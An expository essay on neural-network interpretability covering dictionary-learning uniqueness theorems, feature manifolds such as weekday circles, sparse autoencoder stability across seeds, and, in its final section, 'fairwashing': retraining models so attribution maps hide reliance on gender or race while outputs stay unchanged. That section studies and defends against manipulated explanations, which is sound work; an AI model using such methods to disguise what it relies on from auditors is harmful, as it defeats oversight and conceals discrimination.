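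With more features than dimensions, the features' strengths can be ambiguous even if we know their directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by storing colours in two dimensions, with red, green and blue as the three directions of the triangle. A dark red with strengths (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon with strengths (1, ⅔, ⅔) are both stored at the point (⅓, 0), because equal amounts of all three colours cancel. If we require strengths to be non-negative and allow at most two to be active, only the dark red remains, but the layer can then no longer represent salmon or white.

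Sparsity can therefore determine the strengths once we know the directions, but it does not always determine the directions themselves. If we rotate the triangle by 10 degrees, every point in the plane still lies between two neighbouring directions and is exactly a non-negative combination of them. If strengths can be arbitrarily large, the rotated triangle describes every possible activation with at most two active features, just as the original does. Two dimensions are too few to identify the directions when two features can be active at once.

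### When only one dictionary fits

In more dimensions, sparsity can also fix the directions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general result of this kind. They call a list of strengths k-sparse if at most k of its entries are not zero. Their main assumption is the *spark condition*, which requires that for any two k-sparse lists a and a′,

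A a = A a′ only if a = a′

In other words, no two sparse combinations of features produce the same activations. This holds exactly when every set of up to 2k directions is linearly independent, meaning none is a combination of the others. The triangle meets this condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2. Its three directions add up to zero, so the strengths (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same activations.

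Suppose A satisfies the condition and the data cover the combinations of features well enough. If another dictionary B of the same size also describes all the data exactly with k-sparse strengths b, then

A = B P D and b = P D a

where P reorders the features and D rescales them. Two researchers who both find an exact sparse description have therefore found the same features, except perhaps for their order and the units in which they measure strength. Nothing can remove this remaining ambiguity, since doubling a direction and halving its strength never changes the activations.

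The proof is short when only one feature is active at a time. Each direction in A must be a multiple of some direction in B, because B has to describe it with a single feature. Two directions in A can't be multiples of the same direction in B, since they would then be multiples of each other, which the spark condition forbids. So the two dictionaries match one to one.

The theorem may require a huge amount of data when several features are active at once. One version requires k + 1 random samples of every possible set of k features. With 100 features and k = 2, the total is 14,850 samples. With 4,096 features and k = 10, it is about 4 × 10³⁰, while Bricken and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on 8 billion samples. These amounts are sufficient, but fewer samples may be enough. The theorem also assumes that the rival dictionary has the same size and sparsity as the true one, and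 researchers who study a language model know neither the true size nor the true sparsity.

### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, extended the result to rivals of other sizes. They used AI to prove the theorems in their final form and checked the results in the proof language Lean. The theory starts from a postulate, which is that f(x) = A z(x) holds exactly for every input, with two restrictions:

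- The strengths are sparse. None is negative, and at most K of the M features are active on any input.
- The directions are well-behaved. Each has length one, and ‖A v‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries, where γ is a fixed positive number. This strengthens the spark condition by requiring different sparse combinations to produce clearly different activations.

The uniqueness theorem also assumes that the features are *rich*, meaning that every set of K features occurs together, with strengths that vary freely. The features would not be rich enough if, for example, "cat" and "car" always had equal strength when both were active, because their combined activations would all lie on one line.

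Under these assumptions, no well-behaved dictionary of any size can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K active features per input. An exact dictionary with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K of them on some inputs, and one with the same M and K must be A itself, apart from the order of the features. For example, if a layer has a million features, with at most 30 active on any text, an exact dictionary with fewer directions would need at least 60 of them for some texts. A layer's own ReLU neurons can be such a dictionary, so the theorem allows them as an exact description but implies that they are a less sparse one. Peng and colleagues call the features in A *atomic*.

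This gives a reply to Goodman's puzzle that does not depend on human vocabulary. Describing a photograph of only a cat takes one feature from the pair "cat" and "car", but two from the pair "cat plus car" and "cat minus car". If cats and cars often appear separately, "cat" and "car" give shorter descriptions, whichever words we started with.

Peng and colleagues make the same point with a person who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. Someone with a very small vocabulary might save space with the single word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, this person would need a second word and have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". With two words, they could describe the same scenes more briefly using "tree" and "sidewalk".

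The argument fails if the tree never appears without the sidewalk. Suppose that two features are active at a time, and that trees appear sometimes with sidewalks and sometimes with bicycles. The activations for trees with sidewalks fill part of one plane, and those for trees with bicycles fill part of another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the tree direction. If every tree comes with a sidewalk, every such plane that contains the tree direction also contains the sidewalk direction, so no intersection isolates the tree direction. If the two features are also always equally strong, we observe only the sum of their directions, and (1, 0) + (0, 1) gives the same point as (0.3, 0.9) + (0.7, 0.1).

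If trees and sidewalks always appear together in the training data, the network itself may have only one feature for both. When Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on pairs of features that always occurred together, networks short of space often stored just the average of each pair and discarded the difference. Researchers can sometimes find out whether a network represents the two separately by running it on an unusual input with a tree and no sidewalk, but only if they already suspect that the feature has two parts.

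In an intermediate case, one feature occurs only alongside another, which can also occur without it. Every text about dogs is also about pets, but some texts about pets are not about dogs. Suppose a text about dogs has the pet direction (1, 0) with strength 2 and the dog direction (0, 1) with strength 1, which add up to (2, 1). We get the same sum if the pet strength is 2.5 and the dog direction is (−0.5, 1), still with strength 1. Peng and colleagues note that such alternatives don't change which texts activate each feature. The evidence can therefore show when the dog feature is active without determining its direction.

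### Dictionaries that are too small

A real sparse autoencoder probably has far fewer directions than the layer has features, and it reconstructs activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues' *recovery principle* covers this situation. Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all the features except the m most common. A dictionary with m directions recovers every feature for which

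pᵢ ≥ C T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. "Recovers" means that one learned direction nearly matches the feature's direction and is active on nearly the same inputs. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features that smaller ones found and add rarer ones. The next section takes up the measurements with which Peng and colleagues tested this prediction.

The guarantee is fairly weak. Suppose the probabilities fall with the square of a feature's rank, so that the tenth most common feature is a hundredth as common as the first. With 1,000 directions and C equal to 1, the principle would cover only about the 31 most common features. The true constant may well be larger, in which case the principle would cover fewer. But in simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees.

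The recovery principle requires only that, for any two features, each is sometimes active without the other, not that every combination of features occurs. A further theorem covers parent and child features such as "pet" and "dog". This is an improvement because richness is implausible for language, where many features exclude each other, as a word can't be both "Monday" and "Tuesday". But the researcher must also choose the right K, the training must come close to the best possible result, and the feature strengths must be spread fairly evenly over their range. Shi and colleagues review a separate analysis in which even the best possible sparse autoencoders recovered the true features only under strict conditions on sparsity.

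All these theorems also concern only activations. The idle gender neuron in Sutter and colleagues' thought experiment could have its own entry in the one correct dictionary, even though no later layer uses it. A dictionary can therefore be unique and still include features the network doesn't use.

### Why an impossibility theorem does not contradict this

A well-known theorem seems to imply the opposite. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that try to discover the separate factors behind a set of images, such as an object's size and position, without labels. A representation is *disentangled* if changing one factor changes only one of its coordinates. They proved that finding such a representation without labels is impossible without assumptions about both the method and the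 data.

Suppose the size s and position t of an object vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with the same spread. Define u = (s + t)/√2 and v = (t − s)/√2. These mixtures are also independent, and each follows a bell curve with that same spread. A process that picks u and v at random, converts them to s and t, and then draws the picture produces the same images with the same probabilities as one that starts from s and t. So no method that uses only the images can determine which pair the process started from.

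The theorem generalises this example to any independent factors with a continuous distribution. There are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new factor depends on every old one while the distribution stays the same. The mixtures can be curved functions as well as rotations, so they also exist for factors that don't follow bell curves.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not pick out the well-disentangled models without labels.

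The two results are compatible because Peng and colleagues assume that features are sparse and combine linearly, while Locatello and colleagues assume neither. A sparse feature is exactly zero on most inputs, which a continuous distribution rules out. If two features are each active on 5 per cent of inputs, nearly all the non-zero activations lie along one of two lines. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would roughly double the average number of active features. Sparse data therefore have preferred axes, unlike the round cloud of points that two bell curves produce. The linear form f(x) = A z(x) excludes the curved mixtures. Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that the right assumptions could exploit.

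Sparsity is only one such assumption, and others lead to other unique answers. Independent component analysis finds a unique set of directions if the factors are independent, combine linearly and don't follow bell curves. Principal component analysis looks for the directions along which the data vary most, and usually finds a unique set too. If trees and sidewalks often occur together and vary equally, its two directions are "tree plus sidewalk" and "tree minus sidewalk". So a method's unique answer isn't necessarily the network's own. We also need a reason to think that the network organises its activations in the way the method assumes. For sparsity there is at least a plausible reason, since toy networks can store many features only when those features are rare. This explains why a network might use sparse features, but it doesn't establish that a given language model does.

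### Circles of weekdays

The theorems also assume that each feature has a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports apparent exceptions. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week form a circle in calendar order, as do those for the months. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

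If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, each is about 51 degrees from the next, so adding two days is a turn of about 103 degrees. Each day's position is given by two coordinates, but neither means much alone. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78). Rotating the axes changes every day's coordinates but leaves the circle the same. The plane and the order of the days are therefore better candidates for something real than any pair of axes in the plane.

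Other researchers have since reported curved or many-dimensional structures for numbers, colours, and places and times. They often call these structures *feature manifolds*, a manifold being a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent. But a curve drawn through a few points can be misleading, because the researcher supplies everything between the points. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the space between two weekdays represents anything in a model.

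They averaged the activations for each day, fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved activations along it in equal steps. Their main results are for Llama 3.1 8B. When they intervened in an early layer, the model's later activations and output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. The model was least sensitive to small changes around seven spokes, one for each day, extending outwards from the centre. Interventions in a late layer gave smoother changes, perhaps because late layers mostly represent the output.

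Engels and colleagues had reported that the circle represents time continuously, with early hours shifted towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving activations along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure. Moving them in a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters with empty space between them.

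The circular arrangement of the days of the week is weaker evidence against the single-direction view than it appears, because a sparse dictionary could give each day its own direction and use one at a time. But the uniqueness theorem requires any 2K directions to be linearly independent, where K is the maximum number of features active at once. Seven directions in one plane would violate that condition if K is 2 or more, so the theorem would not apply.

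Peng and colleagues suggest a way around this problem by showing that directions with no special arrangement can still produce a manifold if their strengths are correlated. For example, suppose the seven days of the week have seven directions at right angles, and each day activates its own direction strongly and its two neighbours' weakly. The resulting points lie in a seven-dimensional space, but they form a circle in the two dimensions where they vary most. Peng and colleagues also report that small sets of sparse autoencoder features reproduce the manifolds for dates and for colour codes. The manifolds in these cases can therefore be described in terms of single directions, though that alone does not make this the better description.

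### What a basis of surfaces would be

If some features really are continuous, a list of directions is the wrong kind of answer. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, use a more general equation:

x = Σᵢ Sᵢ fᵢ

Here x stands for the activations, not the input. Each Sᵢ is a matrix whose columns span a subspace, which can be a line, a plane or something larger, and fᵢ is the list of coordinates within it. Most of the fᵢ are zero on any given input. If every subspace is a line, this is the same as f(x) = A z(x).

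Sparse autoencoders trained on points spread evenly around a circle divided it into arcs and used different directions for different arcs, whether they had 4, 8 or 24 directions available. Adding directions kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens. A researcher who counted directions would therefore find 4, 8 or 24 features where there is only one. The positions of the arcs are also arbitrary, since rotating all of them together around an evenly filled circle leaves the loss unchanged.

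This could also prevent an autoencoder from finding other features. In one simulation with unfavourable settings, one common manifold took up most of the directions, and an autoencoder with 100 million directions found only 3 million features. But when Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders soon stopped gaining from extra directions. The researchers leave open which case is closer to real networks.

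In this setting, a feature basis would be a list of subspaces and the shape that the activations form in each one. The weekday entry would be a plane with seven clusters arranged in a circle, and an entry for a continuous quantity might be a plane with a complete ring. Harmless relabelling would then include rotating the axes inside each subspace, as long as the coordinates change to match. Not every feature would have its own direction, but researchers could still agree or disagree about which subspaces belong on the list.

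They would also need a rule for when a plane counts as one feature. Otherwise, we could merge "tree" and "sidewalk" into a two-dimensional feature, and eventually everything into one feature as large as the layer. Independence might provide one. If the strength of "tree" reveals little about the strength of "sidewalk", we have no reason to merge them. On a circle, one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other. But the rule does not settle the weekday case, because seven states that never occur together are also far from independent. Treating them as seven features fits the empty space between the days, while treating them as one keeps the calendar order that the models use to add days.

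## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features each time?

The uniqueness theorems describe ideal dictionaries, but researchers have to use the ones that training produces. Training an SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Researchers can train a second SAE on the same activations with a different seed to check whether it learns the same features. This tests a narrower kind of recurrence than retraining the whole network does, because only the SAE changes. But if the two SAEs learn different features from the same network, they can't both have found its one true set of features.

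### Matching two dictionaries

The order of the directions in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers have to pair up the directions before they can compare two dictionaries. They usually measure how alike two directions are by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two random directions in a space with 768 axes typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. Some researchers pair each direction with its most similar counterpart. Others use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the two methods matched almost exactly the same features.

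The threshold for counting a pair as a match matters more. A common choice is a cosine of 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. In the two-neuron example, the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) has a cosine of about 0.71 with both the A and B axes, so it would count as a match for either, although the axes are at right angles. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) used 0.7 for SAEs trained on GPT-2 but 0.4 for those trained on Gemma 2, another language model. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs for two different models by how strongly their features' activations correlated. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 raised the number of matches from 11,000 to 27,000, or from 8 to 21 per cent of the 131,072 features in each SAE.

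### The same data with another seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on an MLP block of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. For each feature, an SAE has an encoder direction (a row of the matrix M), which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which the SAE adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if both directions matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. For SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

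With nine SAEs for the Pythia block, about 35 per cent of one SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched features are hard to dismiss as noise. One responds to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature's assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and seemed to detect characters inside longer words.

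The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more features could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was also lower for TopK SAEs than for SAEs with a sparsity penalty. TopK SAEs keep the k largest feature strengths on each input and set the rest to zero.

Part of the disagreement comes from training SAEs on too little data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE for Gemma 2 2B trained on just 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, but only 2 per cent of its features strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

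Some disagreement remains even with more training data. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears under a new seed. About half the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about a tenth in at most 5 per cent. When they extended training to 10 billion tokens, about 8 per cent of features were still this unstable.

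The unstable features seem to matter less. Removing them damaged the SAE's reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features did. Descriptions of the unstable features often mention fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Stable features more often respond to phrases such as "so as to" or to words with related meanings.

Two features with similar directions can still do different things, because they may be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into lists of numbers. Li removed one feature's contribution from a layer and recorded the change δ in the network's final output. Removing the feature's partner from another seed gave a second change, δ′. The pair passed if

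Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

where the sums cover a set of images that neither SAE had trained on. A partner with the right effect at half the strength would just pass. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the dictionary. No pairs passed when the second SAE had fixed random directions, or when Li shuffled the partners. So the agreement isn't due to chance, but the result for one layer is a poor guide to another.

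### Splitting, combining and absorbing

Researchers also have to choose the dictionary's size. Leask and colleagues asked whether any size yields what they call canonical units, a unique and complete set of features that cannot be divided further.

One test of completeness was to add directions from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improved, the direction carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already covered that information, and the combined SAE was adding it twice. One GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", while an SAE with 768 features had no similar feature. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 3.29 where this feature was active and 2.70 elsewhere, so it was missing information that the feature carried.

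Other features in the larger SAEs were narrower versions of features in the smaller ones, which is called *feature splitting*. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of characters. In a larger SAE it split into three features, one for letters in such strings, one for digits and one for encoded text. Both sets of features can be correct, just as a small network can have one neuron for cars and a larger network can have several.

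A larger dictionary can also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, with all six directions at right angles. A dictionary of six features can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. A dictionary of nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one active. If the colour and the shape each have strength 1, the total strength falls from 2 to about 1.4, so the sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations even though they add no information.

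Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training an SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a network's activations. The new SAE represented each one as a sum of about four directions from a list of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of a direction's components, a language model picked the right direction out of five options 73 per cent of the time.

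This shows that many directions resemble sums of simpler ones, but it is weaker evidence that the features themselves are compounds. The components explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so much of the Einstein direction may be specific to Einstein. A network could have a separate feature for Einstein and still place its direction near those for scientists and Germany.

*Absorption* happens when a specific feature fires in place of a more general one on some inputs. Paulo and Belrose mention a feature for words that start with L alongside one for the word "lion". Suppose the network represents "lion" by adding a direction for the initial L to a direction for the animal. An SAE that learns these two directions separately needs both to represent "lion", but one that learns their sum as its "lion" direction needs only that one. The feature for initial L then doesn't fire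 on "lion", although it still fires on "lamp" and "letter". Someone who looked only at its top-activating examples would see that it fires on words that start with L, but not that "lion" is an exception.

### The wrong sparsity gives the wrong features

An SAE is even more likely to combine features if it can use only a few at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) showed this in *Sparse but Wrong*, using artificial activations whose true features they knew. The activations had 50 features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE that also used 11 on average recovered all the true features. One that used 18 on average mixed some of them together but still got many right. One that used 5 got every feature at least partly wrong.

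The reconstruction error would not have revealed the mistake, because with 5 active features the trained SAE had a lower error (2.73) than an SAE built from the true features (4.88). If two features often occur together, adding some of the second feature's direction to the first's lets the SAE reconstruct part of both with a single entry. Training therefore moves an SAE away from the true features even if it starts from them.

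The true features in this experiment were at right angles to each other, and there were fewer of them than dimensions, so they should have been easier to recover than features in superposition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think most SAEs in use have too few active features. They propose choosing the sparsity at which an SAE's directions overlap least. In Gemma 2 2B, small sets of SAE features also predicted known concepts best at this sparsity.

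This result makes stability harder to interpret. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, 62 per cent of features were stable in TopK SAEs with 32 features active at a time, but only 50 per cent were stable in those with 80. If 32 is too few, the more stable SAEs may be less accurate, because SAEs trained with different seeds can learn the same mixtures of features.

### SAEs for untrained networks

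Good descriptions are not a reliable sign of a network's true features either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE, then use each description to predict whether the marked tokens in a passage were where the feature was active.

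Average scores for trained and random models were similar in many settings, especially for larger models. Scores fell almost to chance in a control where the researchers replaced each token's usual input numbers with new random ones every time the token appeared.

A random network probably scores well for the same reason that clusters did in Klindt and colleagues' untrained image classifier, which is that random weights still give similar inputs similar activations. If "lion" always produces similar activations, an SAE can learn a direction for them, and "the word lion" will describe that direction accurately. So a high average score isn't evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned.

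The features of trained models still differ from those of random models. Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random models responded to only one or a few. The average scores don't show this difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, the descriptions could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply. So the recurrence of features in the trained GPT-2 depends on the network's training as well as on the text and the SAE.

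Anyone who searches thousands of features for ones related to some topic will also find a few that seem related by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with a statistical method called knockoffs. It took the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia 70M and gave each a decoy, which has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the label. The label was whether a film review was positive or negative. A classifier then used all the features and decoys to predict the label. Let W be the size of a feature's weight in the classifier minus the size of its decoy's weight. The method keeps features with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest cut-off for which

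(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it, so the number of clear losses estimates how many of the clear wins are due to luck. The method is designed so that, on average, no more than about 13 of the 129 features it kept are false discoveries. This guarantee is approximate here because the decoys are generated as if activations followed a bell curve, while SAE features are exactly zero on many inputs.

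Enkhbayar interprets the other 383 features as noise or spurious correlations. But the test only measures information about sentiment, so a feature for place names should fail it even if it is real. A feature that passes helps predict the label, but the language model may not use it.

### What larger dictionaries keep

Peng and colleagues tested their recovery principle, that larger dictionaries keep the common features of smaller ones, on two text-embedding models. These models turn a whole text into a single list of numbers for purposes such as search. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6 per cent of the directions for one model and 69.4 per cent for the other had a match in each of the five larger SAEs, at a threshold of 0.7.

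Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five collections of text. Any two SAEs shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. One collection contained the other four, which probably raised some of these figures. But principal component analysis of the same collections mostly gave no matching directions, and never more than 15 per cent, so similar texts alone don't explain the overlap. As the theory predicts, features that occurred often in both collections were more likely to match.

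The theory also predicts that general features lost through splitting and absorption will return in large enough dictionaries. One example is a feature for words that start with "a". For each beginning, the table gives the share of words that activated this feature.

| Features in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
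| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed part of the general feature. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest ones. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that SAEs mix features together when too few can be active. It also suggests an answer to Leask and colleagues. If one large dictionary can hold both the general feature and the specific ones, smaller dictionaries may be partial versions of the same set.

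The headline figure of 70 per cent covers only about 2,900 of the 131,072 directions in the largest dictionaries, or 2 per cent. It doesn't show how many of the others would recur. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, so there may be a stable core of common features and a much less stable remainder. The measurements also can't show which features a network relies on, because an embedding is the model's final output and no later layer uses it. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream of language models next.

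### Unstable directions in a stable subspace

Directions that don't recur may still lie in a subspace that does. Gerasimov and colleagues illustrated this with artificial 32-dimensional activations built from 100 features. Of these, 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs' directions for them spanned subspaces that were clearly more similar than chance would produce. The uniqueness theorems don't cover features crowded into one plane, such as these 20 or the seven weekday directions. The researchers had put all 20 into the data, so features can be present and still fail to recur.

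In the SAEs for GPT-2, unstable features occupied a subspace with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for stable features. The main dimensions of this subspace in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable features of other SAEs. But a subspace this large contains a good part of almost any direction, so recovering it is much less informative than recovering a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

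In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that directions with many close neighbours recurred more often than isolated ones in Pythia 70M. They had expected crowded directions to be less stable, since an SAE could choose among many similar directions there.

Crowding might make it easier for some nearby direction to pass the threshold of 0.7, so Lim and colleagues compared when the features were active. Matched features fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-closest direction was at most 0.03. So the SAEs had mostly found the same features rather than arbitrary directions in the same region. This is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' account, which concerns the features that fail to recur.

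### Is the tool at fault?

A researcher's choice of settings can remove nearly all the stability. Lim and colleagues found that 64 per cent of features were stable in SAEs with 64 features active at a time, 56 per cent with 128, and 3.4 per cent with 256. The layer has only 512 dimensions, so 256 active features is hardly sparse, and more than two thirds of that SAE's features never fired. The language model was the same each time, so the drop to 3.4 per cent reflects a badly configured SAE. The experiments with artificial data also suggest that the problem lies in the SAEs, because they missed features that were known to be in the data.

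Instability is therefore weak evidence against a true set of features, but a strong reason not to treat one SAE's dictionary as that set. The evidence would be stronger if SAEs with the right sparsity and plenty of data kept learning different common features. So far, common features tend to recur, and most of the doubt is about rare ones. But nobody knows the right sparsity for a real language model, so it is hard to tell when an SAE has it.

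Agreement between SAEs is also limited evidence, because they all have similar training objectives and may learn the same mixtures. Even Li's test has this weakness. If two SAEs both learned "blue square" as one feature, removing it would have the same effect in both, even if the network represented the colour and the shape separately.

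## How can an explanation be changed at will while the model behaves the same?

Two SAEs can give different explanations of the same network by accident, but researchers have also changed explanations deliberately. They choose what an explanation should show, then alter a model or an input until the explanation shows it, while keeping the model's behaviour nearly the same. The simplest example uses only two inputs.

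### An input that never varies

Suppose a model receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is 0 in every example anyone has collected. Compare two models:

Model F: output = x₁

Model G: output = x₁ + 5x₂

F and G give the same answer on all the data, but their saliency maps differ. The gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each input, is (1, 0) for F and (1, 5) for G. By this measure, x₂ doesn't matter to F, but it matters more than x₁ to G. We could replace the 5 with −300 or any other number, and so give x₂ whatever importance we like.

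Both gradients are correct. If x₂ rose from 0 to 1, G's output would rise by 5. But the data contain no such case, so the coefficient of x₂ has no effect on the training loss, and ordinary training does not favor any particular value.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that is harder to spot than an input that is always 0. A bank scores loan applicants on gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so its model discriminates severely against women. The bank then adds a third input, the tax each applicant paid, which is always 0.4 times their income. Because 0.4 × income − tax is 0 for everyone, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing anyone's result. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax.

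A common attribution method multiplies each input by its gradient. For a man with an income of 1, in rescaled units, the original model gives a score of 1, and the method attributes 0.9 of it to gender and 0.1 to income. The altered model gives the same score, but the method now attributes 0.9 to gender, 400.1 to income and −400 to tax. Gender now looks negligible, although the model gives every applicant the same score as before.

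### Why images leave so much freedom

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and most combinations of these numbers look like static. Anders and colleagues assume that realistic images form a surface with d dimensions inside the D-dimensional space of possible inputs, where d is much smaller than D. They proved that for any classifier with bounded gradients, and for any target map, there is another classifier that

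- gives exactly the same outputs everywhere on the surface, and
- has a gradient map whose mean squared difference from the target is at most d/D, after a harmless rescaling of the maps.

If realistic images varied in 1,000 independent ways, for example, the difference would be at most 0.007.

The proof extends the trick with 5x₂. Near any point on the surface, one can choose coordinates so that the first d run along the surface and the others, which are 0 on the surface, lead away from it. Adding Σ vᵢxᵢ over these other coordinates therefore changes no output on the surface, but it lets the manipulator set the slope in each of these directions by choosing vᵢ. The proof then combines these local additions into one smooth function. The manipulator cannot change the d slopes along the surface.

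The theorem guarantees that such a classifier exists, but not that training can find it. Anders and colleagues therefore retrained networks to keep their original outputs while producing attribution maps that resembled the number 42. They did this for handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs. The new maps' similarity to the target was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and the networks' accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. The 42 also appeared in the maps for test images not used in retraining. A single retrained network produced it under three gradient-based methods.

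### Same accuracy or same answers?

Anders and colleagues built on *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019), in which Heo, Joo and Moon retrained three ImageNet classifiers to have misleading attribution maps. Some of the altered networks' maps highlighted the edge of every image, wherever the object was. For others, the researchers used composite images containing both elephants and fire engines. The map for "elephant" then highlighted the fire engine, and vice versa.

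The networks' accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. The misleading maps appeared across the whole validation set, and a network altered to produce them under one attribution method often produced them under others too.

Heo and colleagues also trained a model to predict people's incomes. An attribution method indicated that it relied heavily on race and sex. After retraining, the model was essentially as accurate, but the method no longer showed race and sex as important. A regulator could realistically worry that retraining would hide bias in this way, but it isn't clear how much bias the new explanation hides. The retraining preserved the model's accuracy but not its answer for each person, so the altered model may really have come to rely less on race and sex. Anders and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence on this point because they kept the outputs nearly constant.

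### Explaining only what varies

To counter this manipulation, Anders and colleagues keep only the part of an explanation that lies along the directions in which the data vary. In the two-input example, this changes G's gradient from (1, 5) to (1, 0), the same as F's. In the loan example, income and tax can only change together. Restricting each model's weights to the possible changes gives about 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax in both models, so the discrimination is visible again.

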